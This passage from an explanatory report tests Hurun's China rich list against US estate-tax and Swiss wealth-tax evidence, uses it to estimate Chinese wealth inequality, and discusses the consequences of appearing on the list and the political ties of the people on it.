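UNU-WIDER, a United Nations institute for development research, says Chinese tax data on high earners aren't open to the public, so the best tests of rich lists come from other countries. In *A Comparison of Wealth Estimates for America’s Wealthiest Decedents*, Raub, Johnson and Newcomb of the US tax agency matched people from the Forbes 400, a yearly ranking of the richest Americans, with their estate tax returns. They found returns for 376 people, 181 of whom had been on the list in the year they died or the year before. For those 181, the net worth on the tax return averaged 50% of Forbes's estimate.

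Individual results varied widely, and 15.5% of the 181 left more than Forbes had estimated. The gap was somewhat larger for bigger fortunes. Together, the 181 estates were worth about 44% of Forbes's total, based on the study's averages for men and women. Another 26 Americans left estates large enough for the list but never appeared on it, about half of them because of how Forbes assigns family wealth.

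Part of the gap arises because the two sources measure different things. Forbes credits one person with assets that a couple own jointly, while a tax return includes only the dead person's share. Valuers also discount part-ownership of a business, because a stake shared with other owners is harder to sell. Discounts of 50% or more are not uncommon. For returns filed since 2004, adding back the discounts and jointly held assets raised the tax-return figure from an average of 47% of Forbes's estimate to 58%, which still leaves a large gap.

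In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched the Forbes lists of 2010 to 2020 with tax records and found an even wider gap for people who died single, which spouses can't explain. These people's estates, before deductions, were worth 39% of Forbes's estimates. Balkir, Saez and colleagues think the likely reason is that rich families use various techniques to undervalue assets for tax. Raub and his co-authors are less suspicious, because professionals prepare these returns carefully, and they conclude that Forbes is sometimes "generous". Tax avoidance probably matters a good deal, since heirs save money when a valuation is low.

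Another result from Balkir and colleagues supports Forbes's method, which, like Hurun's, values unlisted companies by comparing them with listed ones. In 2019 the private businesses of people on the Forbes 400 earned about 5% of the value Forbes put on them, almost the same rate as those people's listed shares. If Forbes had valued each dollar of private companies' profits twice as highly as the stock market valued listed companies' profits, the private rate would have been half the listed rate. The result doesn't show that an owner could sell a large private stake at Forbes's price.

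Switzerland taxes wealth every year, so its tax statistics offer another way to check rich lists. *Using Rich Lists to Study the Super-Rich and Top Wealth Inequality* (Baselgia and Martínez, 2024) compares them with a Swiss magazine's annual list of the 300 richest people and families. Using the list, the paper estimates that the richest 0.01% of taxpayers held about 16% of private wealth in recent years, roughly a third more than the tax data suggested. The tax figure is probably too low, partly because some wealthy foreigners are taxed on their living expenses instead of their assets. The list-based figure is probably too high because it includes art and relatives' assets abroad, which the national total leaves out.

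The two Swiss sources also show different growth. The list-based share was roughly stable over two decades, while the tax-based share rose by about half between 2003 and 2019. Careful estimates can therefore differ on how fast top fortunes are growing as well as how large they are, much as Zhang's gain depends on which ByteDance share price Hurun uses.

### What the tests suggest for Zhang

Debts tend to make a rich list's estimate too high, because a founder's shares are easier to trace than personal loans, while hidden assets make it too low. Zhang's debts or hidden assets would have to be very large to change the estimate of his fortune much, since 1% of it is 6.7 billion yuan.

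A discount for a large, hard-to-sell stake could matter far more. ByteDance's buyback price is about 19% below Hurun's valuation, a gap well within the range of discounts on American estate tax returns.

American estates average half of Forbes's estimates, but that ratio can't simply be applied to Zhang's 670 billion yuan. Hurun counts only his own wealth and has no tax bill to reduce by understating it. His fortune is also simpler than those of many of the Americans whose estimates were furthest off. Property made up 18% of the estate in the quarter of cases with the largest gaps, compared with 5% where Forbes came closest. Unlisted shares, by contrast, made up a larger part of the estates where Forbes came closest.

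These tests cast more doubt on the size of Zhang's fortune than on its 43% growth. If Hurun had taken 20% off his wealth in both years, it would have grown from 376 billion to 536 billion yuan, still a 43% gain. A discount affects the growth rate only if it changes from one year to the next, and Hurun's shift away from the buyback price between 2025 and 2026 had much the same effect as removing a discount.

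### Estimating inequality in China

Unlike rich lists, household surveys cover ordinary people well but the richest hardly at all. 新浪财经 reported that 1,282 of the 1,529 people on Hurun's 2026 list live in mainland China. A random survey of 50,000 households would have about a one-in-eight chance of including at least one of them, assuming that mainland China has 500 million households and each person on the list lives in a different one. Anyone it did reach might refuse to answer.

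Economists use a rich list for the very top, a survey for most of the population, and a curve to estimate the fortunes in between. In 2026 Hurun counted 819 people with at least 10 billion yuan and 43 with at least 100 billion. On a Pareto curve through those two points, the number of people falls by a factor of about 19 for each tenfold rise in wealth. The table applies the same rate to smaller fortunes.

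| Wealth of at least | Hurun's count | Number the curve predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion yuan | 43 | 43 (used to fit the curve) |
| 10 billion yuan | 819 | 819 (used to fit the curve) |
| 6.72 billion yuan ($1 billion) | 1,176 | about 1,360 |
| 5 billion yuan | 1,529 | about 1,990 |
| 100 million yuan | 130,000 families in 2021 | about 300,000 |

The curve predicts about 460 more people above 5 billion yuan than Hurun found. Hurun may miss many owners near its threshold, or fortunes of that size may be less common than the curve suggests. The last row compares different years, and its count, which Sun reported from Hurun and an insurer, covers families instead of individuals. Even so, the prediction is more than twice the count, which shows why economists need surveys as well as a curve extended down from a rich list.

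In *Capital Accumulation, Private Property and Rising Inequality in China, 1978-2015* (2017), Piketty, Yang and Zucman combined Hurun's rankings for 2001 to 2016 with household wealth surveys from 1995, 2002, 2010 and 2012. They used a curve whose steepness can vary with wealth. They estimated that the richest tenth of Chinese people held 67% of private wealth in 2015, compared with 72% in the United States and 50% in France. They described their wealth estimates as provisional.

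Estimates of the share of wealth held by China's richest tenth depend heavily on the choice of survey. Piketty and colleagues cite one earlier estimate of 62.1% for 2012, which combined a survey with Hurun's list, and another of 48.4% for 2013. They did not use the survey behind the lower figure in their own work because it had no information on housing values.

Mistakes in Hurun's estimates affect this kind of result, the share of wealth held by the richest tenth, much less than they affect claims about billionaires. If the people on the list were estimated to hold 5% of private wealth and Hurun had overvalued every fortune by a quarter, correcting the error would lower their share by about a fifth but reduce the top tenth's share only from 67% to 66.7%. The effect on the top tenth would be larger if the correction also changed the curve between the list and the survey.

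Rich lists can also change estimates of income inequality, but the results should be read with caution. UNU-WIDER describes a study that added billionaires, company chiefs and business owners to a 2016 household survey. This raised the estimate of China's Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it, from 0.46 to 0.65. If the added group was a tiny part of the population, it would need about 35% of all income to raise the Gini that much. Piketty and his co-authors estimated that the whole top 1% received about 14%. They regard that as a lower bound, but the gap is large enough that 0.65 is probably too high.

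These estimates should not be applied directly to 2026. Researchers would first have to remove the 247 people on the list who live outside the mainland, or their fortunes would inflate the mainland's measured inequality. The property slump has also reduced household wealth since 2015, while the largest technology fortunes have grown. Both changes would tend to raise the top tenth's share, though only new surveys could measure the effect.

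Baselgia and Martínez think rich lists are better evidence of who is rich than of how rich they are. The names on China's list change quickly. Hoogewerf said that 65% of the people on the 2026 list had not been on it ten years earlier. In Switzerland, by contrast, 67% of the families listed in 2010 were still there in 2020. But most of the people under 40 on Hurun's list are not AI founders, since 98 are heirs and only 40 made their own fortunes.

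### What happened to people on the list

*Price of being billionaire in China* (Rui, 2012) describes a study, co-written by Rui, of 117 companies controlled by entrepreneurs in Hurun's top 50 between 1999 and 2007. In the three years after the entrepreneurs appeared on the list, their companies' market value fell significantly. The companies also received fewer government subsidies. Police or other authorities investigated, arrested or charged 16.95% of the entrepreneurs after they appeared on the list, compared with 6.84% of other entrepreneurs over the same period.

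*Paragon or pariah?*, a later journal article by Firth, He and colleagues (2014), reached similar conclusions. The effects were strongest in industries where profits depend on official favours, and giving to charity weakened them. The researchers attribute the effects to many Chinese people's resentment of conspicuous wealth, which pressures the government to look more closely at people on the list.

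The list may not have caused all of this. The people in its top 50 ran bigger and more prominent businesses than most, which could attract investigators anyway. The result may also depend on only about ten people, since 59 of the companies were listed in mainland China and ten cases out of 59 would give the 16.95%. Share prices make the list's effect harder to judge, because people tend to reach the top of a rich list when their shares are expensive. Lei and Zhong lost much of their 2025 gains within a year, which can be explained without Hurun's list.

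Investors' reactions are better evidence that the list itself had an effect. According to Rui, mainland Chinese investors treated an entrepreneur's appearance on the list as bad news, US investors treated it as good news, and Hong Kong investors were in between. A general fall from high prices wouldn't produce these differences. But only 12 of the companies were listed in the United States, and they may have differed from the mainland ones in other ways.

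The effect is probably weaker for most people on the 2026 list. Few of them are as prominent as the top 50 were from 1999 to 2007, and Zhang was famous long before Hurun ranked him first. AI and chip founders also work in industries the government wants to expand. That support could make officials more tolerant, but it also makes some of these companies dependent on official favour, and the study found the strongest effects among such companies.

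Companies also tended to report lower profits after their owners appeared on the list, apparently to avoid attention. If privately held companies still do this, Hurun will underestimate their owners' wealth, because it uses profits to estimate what those companies are worth.

### Political ties and policy

Entrepreneurs can protect themselves by building political connections. In a survey of Chinese start-ups summarised by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2022), those with political ties saw hardly any increase in unauthorised levies, while those without political representation faced significant risks. *Becoming global billionaires from mainland China* (Xiao, 2023), a study of mainland billionaires from 2004 to 2018, describes foreign investors as another way round political and financial obstacles and gives Jack Ma as an example. ByteDance, which had early American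 backers, fits that pattern better than newer AI companies that raise money from Chinese investors.

Few people on Hurun's list hold national political posts. In 2026, 87 of them, or 5.7%, belonged to the National People's Congress, China's legislature, or to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, its main political advisory body. The share was 6% a year earlier and was lowest in 2021, at 5.1%.

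Hurun's release says the 87 is ten more than in 2025, but its own breakdown implies an increase of only two. The number in the legislature stayed at 44 and the number in the advisory body rose by two to 43, which puts the 2025 total at 85. That matches the 6% reported for that year's 1,434 names. The share fell because the list grew faster than the number of members. Both bodies serve five-year terms that began in 2023, so most newcomers have had little chance to join. The new terms in 2028 will be a better test of whether AI founders are gaining political influence.

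Official attitudes to private wealth have changed quickly before. An opinion column in the NZ Herald says the government tolerated the growing fortunes of technology founders until late 2020, when Ma criticised regulators and Alibaba's share price then collapsed. By 2022 Beijing was putting more emphasis on reducing inequality under the slogan "common prosperity", according to Sun. Hurun now presents AI founders as central to China's hopes of technological self-reliance, but Ma's experience suggests that helping the economy does not guarantee a founder lasting political protection.
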